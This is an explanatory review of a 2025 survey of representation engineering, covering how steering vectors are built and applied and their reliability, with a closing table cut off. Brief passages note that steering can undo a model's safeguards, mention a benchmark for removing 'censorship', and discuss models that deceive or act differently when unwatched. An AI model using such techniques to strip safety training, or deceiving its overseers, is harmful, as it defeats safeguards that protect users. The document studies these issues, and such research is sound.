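# Bartoszcze et al.'s 2025 survey of representation engineering and its open problems

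## What the survey covers and the ideas it rests on

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for controlling a large language model through its internal activity. A practitioner finds where that activity represents a concept, such as honesty or harmfulness, then changes it while the model runs so that the model's answers show more or less of the concept. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, usually stay the same. Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the weights further, and prompting changes only the input text.

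The term "representation engineering" comes from the Center for AI Safety's *Representation Engineering*, which presented its approach as a "top-down" alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network from the bottom up, through its small parts. The distinction has since become less clear, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as one of several tools of mechanistic interpretability.

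Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) posted *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of the field, in February of that year. The nine authors wanted to formalize the field's goals and methods, compare it with rival approaches and set a research agenda. Their work was supported by AI Safety Camp, which brings volunteers together for research projects, and the Feuer Scholarship at the University of Warwick. Three days later, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) posted another survey of the field, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. The Bartoszcze survey seems to have stayed a preprint, and it still contains small errors. One citation includes a question mark, and the text credits a method called SADI to the reference that the survey's own table gives for a different method, SARA.

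Lukasz Bartoszcze, the lead author, founded Wisent, a company that builds products on representation engineering. On Wisent's Product Hunt page, he offered a chatbot that lets users combine "control vectors" into personas and call them from their own software. A Wisent job advert also describes a diagnostics platform for businesses, and the company gives away a package that looks for hallucinations and harmful outputs in a model's internal activity. By May 2026, Wisent's public projects also included a benchmark of how well a method removes a model's "censorship". This commercial interest is a reason to read the survey's account of benefits with care, but it is less of a concern for the list of problems, which works against that interest.

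### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's list. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. The 7-billion-parameter Llama models, used in much of this research, have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each of these activations can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, called the activation space.

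In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. As Barez and colleagues explain, its value at any layer is the token's starting numbers plus everything that earlier layers have added. These additions come from attention, which mainly moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron, which mainly transforms information at a single token. This design makes intervention easy, because anything a researcher adds to the residual stream partway through the model reaches the later layers by the same route as the model's own additions.

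### Reading and control

Bartoszcze and colleagues divide representation engineering into two steps. In the first, representation reading, the researcher looks for a concept in the model's activations. This usually involves contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. For example, the two inputs might be the same question, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to lie. The researcher runs many such pairs through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. The average difference between the honest and dishonest activations gives a direction in activation space. The researcher can instead train a probe, a small classifier that learns to separate the two sets of activations.

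In the simplest form of representation control, the practitioner uses the direction as a steering vector, multiplying it by a number called the steering strength (α) and adding the result to the activations as the model generates its answer. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it.

Success at the first step, reading information from a model's activations, does not guarantee that the information governs the model's behaviour. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, trained probes on small Qwen models to detect whether a request called for an external tool. The probes were almost never wrong, yet the models failed to call a tool for over 80 percent of the requests that needed one. Control also tests whether a direction found by reading has a causal effect on the output. In one of the models, adding the corresponding direction at α = 1 raised the probability of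 tool-calling tokens by about 5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by as much, while a random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

### Why directions, and why they overlap

Adding a vector makes sense only if the concept corresponds to a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode concepts as directions, so the further an activation lies along the honesty direction, for example, the more strongly honesty is present. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only some concepts, while the strong form covers all of them, which would make any activation roughly a sum of concept directions in different amounts. Bartoszcze and colleagues conclude that some concepts fit the hypothesis and others probably do not. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation rather than a universal law.

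Steering needs only the weak form to hold, and only for the concept being steered. But the weak form doesn't let us predict which concepts qualify. A failed attempt doesn't rule a concept out either, because a method can miss a direction that exists, as Wehner and colleagues point out.

The second idea is superposition. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, so if a model stores more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. The superposition hypothesis holds that this happens on a large scale in language models. If two directions overlap by a tenth (a cosine of 0.1), pushing the activation 10 units along the first also moves it 1 unit along the second. One such shift may be harmless, but when many directions overlap, a single push causes many of them. Steering would therefore have side effects, meaning any change other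 than the intended one, even if the practitioner had found exactly the right direction.

Bartoszcze and colleagues say that the success of steering depends on the geometry of a model's representations. If concepts are not linearly separable, or depend on one another, adding a vector to change one may also change others. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as superposition predicts, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arose without any shortage of dimensions.

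### The taxonomy and its ranking

The survey's main table lists forty methods, with the part of the model each one changes, its goal and a performance mark. The goals are personalization, security, truthfulness and better task performance. The text sorts the methods into six groups.

| Group | What the practitioner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear vectors | Adds the same vector at the same strength throughout | Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages the differences over many contrast pairs |
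| Dynamic strength | Lets the strength vary with the input or the stage of the answer | Dynamic Activation Composition adjusts several vectors during generation |
| Several models | Uses one model to improve another | InferAligner takes safety vectors from an aligned model and applies them to a different one |
| Fine-tuning alternatives | Trains small add-ons or changes a limited part of the model | Representation Finetuning uses 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a common light form of fine-tuning |
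| Sparse autoencoders | Trains a network to split activations into many features, few of them active at once, and steers with those | SPARE makes a model favour either its stored knowledge or the text in the prompt |
| Others | Various | Circuit Breakers redirect the activations behind harmful outputs so that the model does not complete them |

The survey's groups of methods are not strictly separate. Its section on linear vectors includes GRATH, in which a model writes its own training pairs and is then fine-tuned on them, and Conditional Activation Steering, which intervenes only when an input resembles a preset condition.

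The ranking is the weaker part. Bartoszcze and colleagues judge a method's performance by whether later research has shown it to be less effective, whether it damages fluency, and how widely the original paper tested it across concepts. The first criterion favours methods that nobody has retested. The third is useful to know, but it measures the thoroughness of the paper rather than the strength of the method. Fluency is the most relevant of the three, but it depends heavily on the chosen steering strength, and Bartoszcze and colleagues observe that popular multiple-choice benchmarks do not reveal its loss. They give no weights for combining the three criteria, and they use a single column of marks for methods as different as a hate-speech detector and a technique for making a model explore more before it decides.

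At best, the marks show which methods have known complaints against them. Ranking the methods would require comparing them all on the same models, concepts and tests, and the lack of such a comparison is the first of the survey's open problems.

Wehner and colleagues used a more transparent method to answer a coarser question. For each paper, they recorded whether representation engineering or a rival approach controlled the target concept better. Representation engineering did better than fine-tuning in 18 papers, equally well in 3 and worse in 5. They warn that most of these comparisons come from papers proposing a representation engineering method.

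### The ten open problems

Four problems come under the heading of standardization:

1. Evaluation: researchers measure steering in different ways and often skip out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those from which they built the vector.
2. Parameter choice: each study picks its own number of examples, tokens, layers and strength, so results are hard to compare and practitioners fall back on brute-force search.
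3. Theory: nobody can explain well why an intervention works or predict which layer and strength will suit it.
4. Generalization: in some datasets nearly half the inputs are anti-steerable examples, on which steering produces the opposite of the intended change.

Four concern multimodal models, which handle images or video as well as text:

5. Negative transfer: an intervention that improves one modality may damage another, as when a vector for happiness makes the ingredients in a cooking video more prominent.
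6. Tokenization: many of these models convert images into discrete codes, and that step blocks the gradients on which some methods rely.
7. Meaning of directions: it is hard to say what adding a given vector will change in a picture or a video.
8. Non-linear interactions: where concepts are not directions, or depend on one another, adding a vector may not isolate any of them.

The last two are ethical:

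9. Dual use: a practitioner can reverse any beneficial intervention, and can use steering vectors to undo a model's safeguards.
10. Bias: steering may amplify prejudices from the training data, or suppress legitimate views.

The ten problems differ in kind. Experiments support the first four, whereas the multimodal entries are mostly forecasts, which the survey introduces as difficulties "likely to occur". The eighth seems misplaced, because the methods and evidence it cites concern language models. The loss of general ability under steering oddly has no entry of its own, although the abstract names it among the main risks.

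The list fits poorly with how Bartoszcze has advertised the technology. On Product Hunt, the founder promised models that are "safe, hallucination-free, happy or depressed" on request. The survey's evidence on hallucination is much more modest. It describes methods that lower the rate of false answers but leave it some way above zero. This reduction was mostly shown by building a vector from one part of a benchmark called TruthfulQA and testing it on the rest, so the test questions were much like those used to build the vector. The fourth open problem is a reason to doubt that the reduction extends to other questions.

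The survey also makes conflicting claims about performance. In the section on benefits, Bartoszcze and colleagues write that targeted adjustments improve performance "without compromising generalization", and they suggest strengthening a representation of "clinical accuracy" in medical diagnosis without citing an experiment that did so. A few pages later they report that steering vectors often degrade performance on harmless inputs, and the evidence supports this later claim.

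### The other survey

Wehner and colleagues present theirs as the first comprehensive survey of the field, although the Bartoszcze survey had appeared three days earlier. They published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, with the journal's Survey Certification. It draws on more than 130 papers. Unlike the Bartoszcze survey, it leaves out activation patching, which replaces activations outright with those from another run.

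The more useful difference is that Wehner and colleagues add a step, "operationalization", between identifying a concept and controlling it. In this step, a practitioner decides whether to treat the concept as a direction, a region or something more complicated. This makes the linear representation hypothesis an explicit choice that the practitioner can revise, whereas a two-step account tends to leave it implicit in the method.

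The challenges they list overlap heavily with the ten above. Both groups report poor results on out-of-distribution inputs, sensitivity to parameters, inputs on which steering backfires, and doubts about linearity. On unreliability, both draw on experiments by Daniel Tan, a coauthor of the second survey, and colleagues, so their agreement is not fully independent. Wehner and colleagues do not list multimodal models or ethics as challenges, but they separately list lost capabilities, steering several concepts at once, and steering long answers, for which there is little evidence that it works.

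They also raise a difficulty outside the ten. An instruction to be honest may activate a representation of "I will be honest" or, in a model that is trying to deceive, one closer to "the human wants me to be honest". Contrast pairs built from such instructions could produce a vector for either.

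## Finding a direction and checking that it captures the concept

### Writing pairs and choosing a token

A common method for finding a direction starts with multiple-choice questions. For example, a question in one dataset on short-sightedness asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, with the options labelled (A) and (B). The researcher makes a contrast pair from two copies of the question, one ending with the letter of the impatient choice and the other with the letter of the patient choice. Across the dataset, each letter should stand for the impatient choice about half the time. Otherwise, the direction will partly represent the choice of one letter over the other.

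The researcher must also choose which token's activation to record. This method records the activation at the answer letter, where the two inputs differ. Bartoszcze and colleagues think it helps to confine the behaviour to one token, because open-ended text would add noise. Other methods record the activation at the last token before the answer, or average the activations over all the response's tokens.

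The choice of prompt changes the vector a great deal. Braun's master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), compared seven kinds of prompt. They differed in whether they included the answer letter and whether an instruction or five worked examples came before the question. For the same behaviour, vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost at right angles. One reason Braun gives is that a model computes something different when it is about to produce an answer letter than when it has just read one. Yet no kind of prompt produced vectors that steered clearly better than the others.

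### Three ways to compute the vector

Suppose there are N contrast pairs. Let aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ be the two activations for pair i, and let dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ be their difference. The simplest method, difference in means, averages these differences:

v = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

The average difference between paired positive and negative activations equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, so how the examples are paired does not affect the result.

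The second method uses the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they extend furthest:

v = the unit vector u that maximizes Σ (u · dᵢ)²

The sign of u is arbitrary, so the researcher has to check which way along it the concept gets stronger.

The third method trains a linear probe to tell positive activations from negative ones, and uses its weights as the vector:

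P(positive | a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)), v = w

Training a probe picks the weights w and bias b that best predict the labels. Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making models more truthful, uses probes to choose which attention heads to change. A probe can give little weight to noisy dimensions and rely on any that happen to separate the two groups. This makes it good at classification, but the direction that best separates the groups may not be the one that best moves an activation from one group to the other.

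An average also conceals how well the pairs agree. Here are two sets of differences in a space of two dimensions:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (2, 1), (2, −1), (−1, 0) | (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2), (1, 0) |
| Average | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cosine of each difference with the average | 0.89, 0.89, −1 | 0.98, 0.98, 1 |
| Mean cosine | 0.26 | 0.99 |

The two sets of examples produce identical steering vectors, but only the second set is consistent. In the first, one pair in three points in the opposite direction.

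The second set also shows how the principal-component method can fail. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average from the data, which here leaves (0, 0.2), (0, −0.2) and (0, 0). The first component is therefore vertical, at right angles to the direction the pairs share. A researcher can avoid this by skipping the subtraction, as the formula above does, or by reversing the sign of a random half of the differences.

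Bartoszcze and colleagues prefer difference in means. They write that benchmarks found principal components to be "not optimal", and that Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which averages the differences, was the most reliable of the simple methods and has a theory to explain why. They cite a single reference for these claims. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) chose the average simply because its length already suits the scale of the model's activations, whereas a principal component has length 1 and needs tuning. They also cite earlier work in which the two methods gave very similar directions. On this evidence, difference in means is a sensible default, but the choice of formula probably matters less than the choice of pairs.

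### How many examples

The studies in the survey used from one contrast pair to 10,000 examples. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that extra examples take more computing time and improve accuracy only slightly. Braun measured the point at which more pairs make little difference by comparing vectors from small random subsets with a vector from 500 pairs. For most of 36 datasets, the cosine similarity to the 500-pair vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These similarities are slightly inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs.

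A vector can be stable and still fail to capture the concept. If every contrastive pair has the same flaw, adding more pairs only gives a more precise estimate of the flawed direction.

### Vectors that capture something else

Bartoszcze and colleagues give the example of a "truthful" vector built from a dataset whose truthful examples are mostly simple sentences. Adding it might make the model write more simply without making it more truthful. A vector meant to produce non-toxic answers might instead capture avoidance of controversial topics, and a model steered with it would shut down legitimate discussion. Both examples are hypothetical, but they show why the contrasting texts in each pair should match closely in everything except the intended concept.

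Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, tested whether a single vector represents only one concept. They built an "unsafe" vector by subtracting the average activation over safe responses from the average over seriously unsafe ones. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between each unsafe activation and the most similar safe one, to find a small number of recurring components. The unsafe vector contained components related to refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

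So a vector with a single label can combine several behaviours, some of which the label doesn't suggest. But the datasets in this study were broad. The other comparison was between answers to biomedical questions and answers to general instructions, and these are bound to differ in many concepts. The method also uses language models as judges to discard duplicate components, so the remaining ones are distinct partly by design. A vector from closely matched pairs might combine fewer behaviours.

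### How often steering backfires

Until 2024, researchers mostly reported the average effect of a steering vector, but Tan and colleagues looked at its effect on individual inputs. They built CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's stated personality, opinions and goals, and tested them mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that showed the target behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the "steerability", and an input with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

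Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushed the model the wrong way. The survey's "nearly 50 percent" is therefore accurate for some datasets, as Bartoszcze and colleagues wrote, but it is at the high end of the range. Braun tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 similar datasets and found that about a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, with rates between 3 and 50 percent for individual datasets. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also push about half of the inputs the wrong way, so a rate near 50 percent suggests that the extraction missed the behaviour, not that it found the behaviour and reversed it.

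Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters, yet some vectors worked much better when the target answer was B, and others when it was A. When the options were "Yes" and "No", vectors usually worked better if the target was "Yes". Balancing the data keeps a constant preference for one letter out of the vector, but it doesn't make the model respond equally to the vector whichever letter is the target. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

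The same study tested out-of-distribution inputs by changing the prompt. For example, the researchers added "You believe you are not being watched by humans", or the opposite, to a question about surveillance. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the changed ones too, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The average effect was weaker on the changed prompts, though, particularly for Qwen. The changes were fairly mild, since the questions and answer format stayed the same.

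The survey misreports what Tan and colleagues found about generalization. Bartoszcze and colleagues say that generalization is "strongly correlated" with the similarity between the source and target prompts. Tan and colleagues instead measured how similarly the unsteered model behaved under the two prompts, and they called the correlation with generalization weak (0.26 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen). They found a stronger correlation (0.63 and 0.86) between similar behaviour and similar steering vectors, but that is little evidence of how well the vectors work. Even a weak correlation is a problem for practitioners, who usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

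Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.77. The two models differ in size, design and training data, so ease of steering probably depends on the behaviours or on the examples used to represent them.

### Predicting which vectors will work

The worked example suggests a diagnostic: how closely do the individual differences agree with their average? Braun computed this mean cosine for each dataset. Higher agreement went with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable examples. So did a second measure, the gap between positive and negative activations along the steering direction:

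d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

Here the means and variances are those of the activations' positions along that direction. A large d′ means that the two groups barely overlap.

The link with effect size may partly reflect the lengths of the vectors. When differences of similar length point in different directions, they partly cancel out, so their average is shorter. Braun applied the same multiplier to every vector without equalizing their lengths, so the datasets with consistent examples were also steered more strongly. The link with anti-steerable examples is more convincing, because that measure depends on the direction of the change and not its size.

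Braun also trained classifiers on the same activations, and these could separate the two groups even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence for another case of reading without control, because the classifiers were tested on the activations used to train them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels, so a classifier's accuracy is informative only when measured on new examples.

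High agreement is also easy to produce by changing the prompt. When Braun put an instruction before the question and left out the answer letter, vectors from as few as 10 pairs had cosines above 0.9 with the full vector, but they steered no more reliably. The pairs presumably agreed more partly because they shared the instruction. The diagnostic is useful for comparing behaviours under one kind of prompt, but rewriting prompts to raise the score may not improve steering.

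*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, September 2026) extended this work to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the positive and negative groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and controlling for differences between datasets or between layers barely reduced this. The mean cosine did almost as well.

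To find out why, they built artificial activations from a known concept direction plus other features acting as noise. Difference in means recovered the true direction better when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher (rank correlation 0.91), but its accuracy was unrelated to the maximum overlap between the features. A low ratio in a real model may therefore mean that the vector points the wrong way, which better examples could fix. But the artificial data had no behaviour to steer, so this experiment cannot show that overlap is harmless.

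A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 40 percent of the variation unexplained, and all of these results come from multiple-choice questions. The diagnostics take little enough compute to run on every new vector, and a poor score is a good reason to discard one, though even a vector that scores well may not have the intended effect on a particular input.

### How far concepts are directions

Braun concludes that steering fails when one straight direction is too simple to describe a behaviour, which challenges the linear representation hypothesis. Bartoszcze and colleagues also doubt the hypothesis, citing evidence that a model trained on the moves of a board game represents the state of the board in a highly non-linear way. As Braun recounts, though, Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a model trained on Othello does represent the board linearly, which earlier probes had missed. They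 changed the model's predicted moves by adding and subtracting the linear directions.

Successful steering is only weak evidence that a concept is a direction across the whole space. A vector can work on inputs like those it came from even when the concept is not linear overall, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Tan and colleagues point out that out-of-distribution inputs are a harder test. On that test, linearity holds well for some behaviours and poorly for others, which fits the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis.

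Another check is whether one concept can change without affecting others. The ordinary cosine between two concepts' directions can suggest interference that does not occur. Suppose one concept has the direction (1, 0) and another has (1, 1). The ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees, so adding the second seems to add some of the first. But if the model computes the first concept's value as the first coordinate minus the second, adding (1, 1) leaves that value unchanged. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed measuring angles with a "causal inner product" instead, chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Bartoszcze and colleagues recommend estimating it before judging whether two concepts are independent.

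Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that no way of measuring angles can remove all the overlap between concepts. Whichever measure is used, a space can't have more directions at right angles to each other than it has dimensions, so three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space must interfere.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't determine how large the overlap is. In 4,096 dimensions, more than 20,000 directions can fit with no two overlapping by more than a tenth. Whether that much interference matters depends on how many concepts are active at once.

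Gao and colleagues explain why similar inputs respond differently to steering. For each input, they draw an axis from the current activation to one that would express the target concept fluently. A steering vector built from other inputs will usually point slightly to one side of this axis, and the sideways part brings in other concepts. Depending on its direction, the sideways part can make the target concept appear sooner or hold it back. The cylinder in the paper's title consists of this axis and the plane of sideways directions around it.

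They also argue that you can't tell from activations alone whether the sideways part will help, because when there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference. If three concepts lie at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (1, 1) could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together.

They tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts, mainly on Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. As predicted, removing the sideways part delayed the concept's appearance but kept the text coherent for longer. Inputs with similar differences did not need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.03). That null result fits the hypothesis, but noisy measurements would also produce it, and these may have been noisy because a language model judged when each concept appeared. A safer conclusion is that steering is easier to predict for a whole dataset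 than for one input, which also reconciles this work with the diagnostics above.

Two 2026 studies are relevant to the traditional argument for superposition, which is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), by Anthropic researchers, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

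These findings weaken the traditional argument and make single neurons a more attractive target for intervention, but they don't ensure that a steering vector changes only the intended concept. A steering vector usually acts on the residual stream, where the outputs of all the neurons add up. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons in each layer but only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so the neurons' output directions must overlap even if each neuron represents only one concept. Single-concept neurons also wouldn't fix a badly chosen set of contrast pairs. Cammarata's separate counting of positive and negative activations hints at another problem. If a neuron's positive and negative activations can represent different concepts, reversing a vector may bring in an unrelated concept instead of the opposite one.

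## Applying the direction: layer, strength and several concepts at once

Once a practitioner has a steering vector v, the simplest way to change an activation R is:

R′ = R + αv

The later layers then receive R′ instead of R. The formula does not specify which layer to change, how large α should be, or which tokens to steer.

### Which layer

Bartoszcze and colleagues found that studies steering a single layer use a middle one, usually layer 15 or 16 in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a search on the small GPT-2 model, middle layers worked best, and steering one of them worked about as well as steering all of them. Probing has also found that concepts tend to be less linear in early layers, which makes linear steering less suitable there. A change made in a late layer leaves few layers to act on it. However, Bartoszcze and colleagues also cite searches in which the best layer differed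 between concepts and models. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) searched four models for the layers where CAA vectors had the largest effect on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) looked for the best layers for steering honesty and compassion in a much larger model.

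| Model | Layers in the model | Best layers | Depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 35–42% | Raj |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 39–52% | Raj |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 42–48% | Raj |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 63–70% | Raj |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 26 and 29 | 33–37% | Herbster and colleagues |

The middle layers are a reasonable place to start a search, but neither the layer number nor the relative depth carries over reliably. The best layer can also be close to layers where steering damages the text. In the 70-billion-parameter model, plain addition of a compassion vector worked best at layer 29, but high strengths severely damaged the text beyond layer 30. Raj chose layers by the size of the effect alone, so other layers might offer a better balance between effect and damage.

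### How strong

Bartoszcze and colleagues collected values of α ranging from 0.25 to 4. Too small an α changes nothing, while too large an α distorts the activation so much that the model writes nonsense.

These values are hard to compare, because the vectors that α multiplies differ in length, and so do the activations they are added to. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, found that the length of activations grows steeply from layer to layer. Suppose αv has length 5 and is at right angles to the activation. Adding it turns an activation of length 10 by 27 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 3 degrees.

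Raj's solution is to report a relative strength as well:

η = length of αv / typical length of an activation at that layer

In the example, η is 0.5 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Reporting η makes results easier to compare, but finding the best value still requires a search.

### Which tokens

Some methods steer only the first token of the answer, some steer every token, and some start at full strength and fade. The argument for stopping early is that steering compounds. A more positive first token already makes the model more likely to continue positively, and steering the next token adds to that effect. In the GPT-2 experiments, steering only the first token worked almost as well as steering every token.

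Herbster and colleagues argue for steering throughout the answer. They cite evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, so a safeguard that acted only there would leave the rest unprotected. Whether to steer throughout probably depends on the purpose. A cheerful tone may persist once started, but a defence against a malicious instruction has to keep working while the instruction remains in the prompt.

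With 32 layers, nine strengths and three timings, there are 864 combinations to try for each concept and model. Practitioners have to search through them because of the lack of theory, the survey's third open problem. For the same reason, they can't explain why interventions succeed only within a certain range of strengths.

### Why the cost grows faster than the benefit

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) give a partial theory of steering strength in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They compared how quickly steering produces the wanted behaviour with how quickly it harms performance on other tasks. They defined alignment as the probability of a desired response minus that of an undesired one, and helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question.

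For alignment, they assume the vector separates desired from undesired answers at the model's last layer. Each extra unit of α then widens the gap between the two by at least a fixed amount, so alignment rises roughly linearly until it levels off near its maximum.

For an unrelated question, they assume that the vector acts as random noise, raising the scores of some answers and lowering others. Take two equally likely wrong answers, and let the noise raise one score by x and lower the other by x. Their combined weight goes from 2 to

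eˣ + e⁻ˣ ≈ 2 + x²

The terms proportional to x cancel, and what remains grows with the square of x. Small vectors therefore do little harm, but the harm increases faster and faster as the vectors get larger.

As an illustration, let the benefit be 0.3α and the cost 0.05α², measured on the same scale:

| α | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
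| 3 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0 |

The net benefit is highest at α = 3 and falls to zero at α = 6. Going from 2 to 3 more than doubles the loss in accuracy and raises the net benefit by only 0.05, so a cautious practitioner might stop at 2. Practitioners also have to decide how much lost accuracy a given gain in safety is worth, because the theory can't settle that.

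Wolf and colleagues tested the predictions on two versions of Llama 2 13B. They steered the untuned version away from harmful and racist responses and the chat version towards them, then gave both models programming tasks and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The curves had the predicted shapes. At a strength of 2.5, alignment had changed sign while the loss of helpfulness was still moderate. The theory predicted the numbers less well. The rate at which alignment changed was 0.5 to 3 when fitted to the behaviour, but 0.1 to 0.4 when estimated from the activations. A practitioner would still need to measure the curves to find the best strength.

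Bartoszcze and colleagues misstate this result in two ways. They write that strength "beyond the steering vector norm" causes the quadratic loss, which implies that weaker steering causes none. In the theory, the loss begins as soon as the strength rises above zero, though it is small at first. They also equate helpfulness with fluency, whereas Wolf and colleagues measured correct answers. A model can be fluent but wrong, and it can also pick the right option on a test while its longer answers are incoherent.

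### What recent measurements show

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deception, with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. As strength increased, the target behaviour first increased and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. Mean coherence was 49.3 out of 100 under steering, against about 88 when they prompted the model to adopt the behaviour instead. The steering average covers all trials and isn't broken down by strength, so it may include settings that no practitioner would choose.

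The type of behaviour mattered too. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but much lower on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a model's disposition but cannot supply the knowledge that an impersonation needs. They tested only one layer, though, and another might work better for impersonation.

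Standard benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from six personas, including "evil" and "humorous". MMLU scores fell by no more than half a percent for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Perplexity, which here measures how unlikely the steered text is under the unsteered model, did not reliably track the collapse. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths. The exception for hallucination makes sense, because steering with a vector for making things up should affect whether answers are correct.

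This finding also casts doubt on the survey's claim that strengths above 1 do no visible harm when applied to a single layer. The survey cites the paper that introduced CAA, but by the survey's own account, that paper checked general performance with MMLU, which may have missed damage. Bas and Novak also steered a single layer, and their model's text deteriorated badly.

MMLU does reveal damage in some set-ups. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that finds relevant sparse-autoencoder features from a plain description and changes them. They asked for 14 styles, such as "funny" or "professional", on 171 MMLU questions. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 66 percent when they prompted for the styles and 46 percent with Auto Steer. On a 70-billion-parameter one, it was 87 and 73 percent. The styles came through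 only somewhat more strongly with Auto Steer than with prompting. The damage may have shown because the models had to write out their reasoning before answering. When that reasoning was incoherent, it often ended in a wrong answer or none.

The survey's most striking figure for lost ability is a drop of up to 15 to 20 percent on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. It is hard to tell which interventions this applies to, because Bartoszcze and colleagues cite the papers behind Circuit Breakers and KL-Then-Steer, which trains a model to behave normally while steered, but elsewhere credit both methods with preserving general performance. The figure may come from simpler methods tested for comparison.

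Raj's study comes closest to showing practitioners how much steering is possible for a given loss in benchmark performance. Raj steered seven behaviours in both directions in four models. In each case, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect that kept the estimated loss within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. To allow for chance, the upper end of the loss's confidence interval had to stay within the limit. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions.

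| Budget | Cases with a usable strength (of 56) | Cases that also passed on new questions | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
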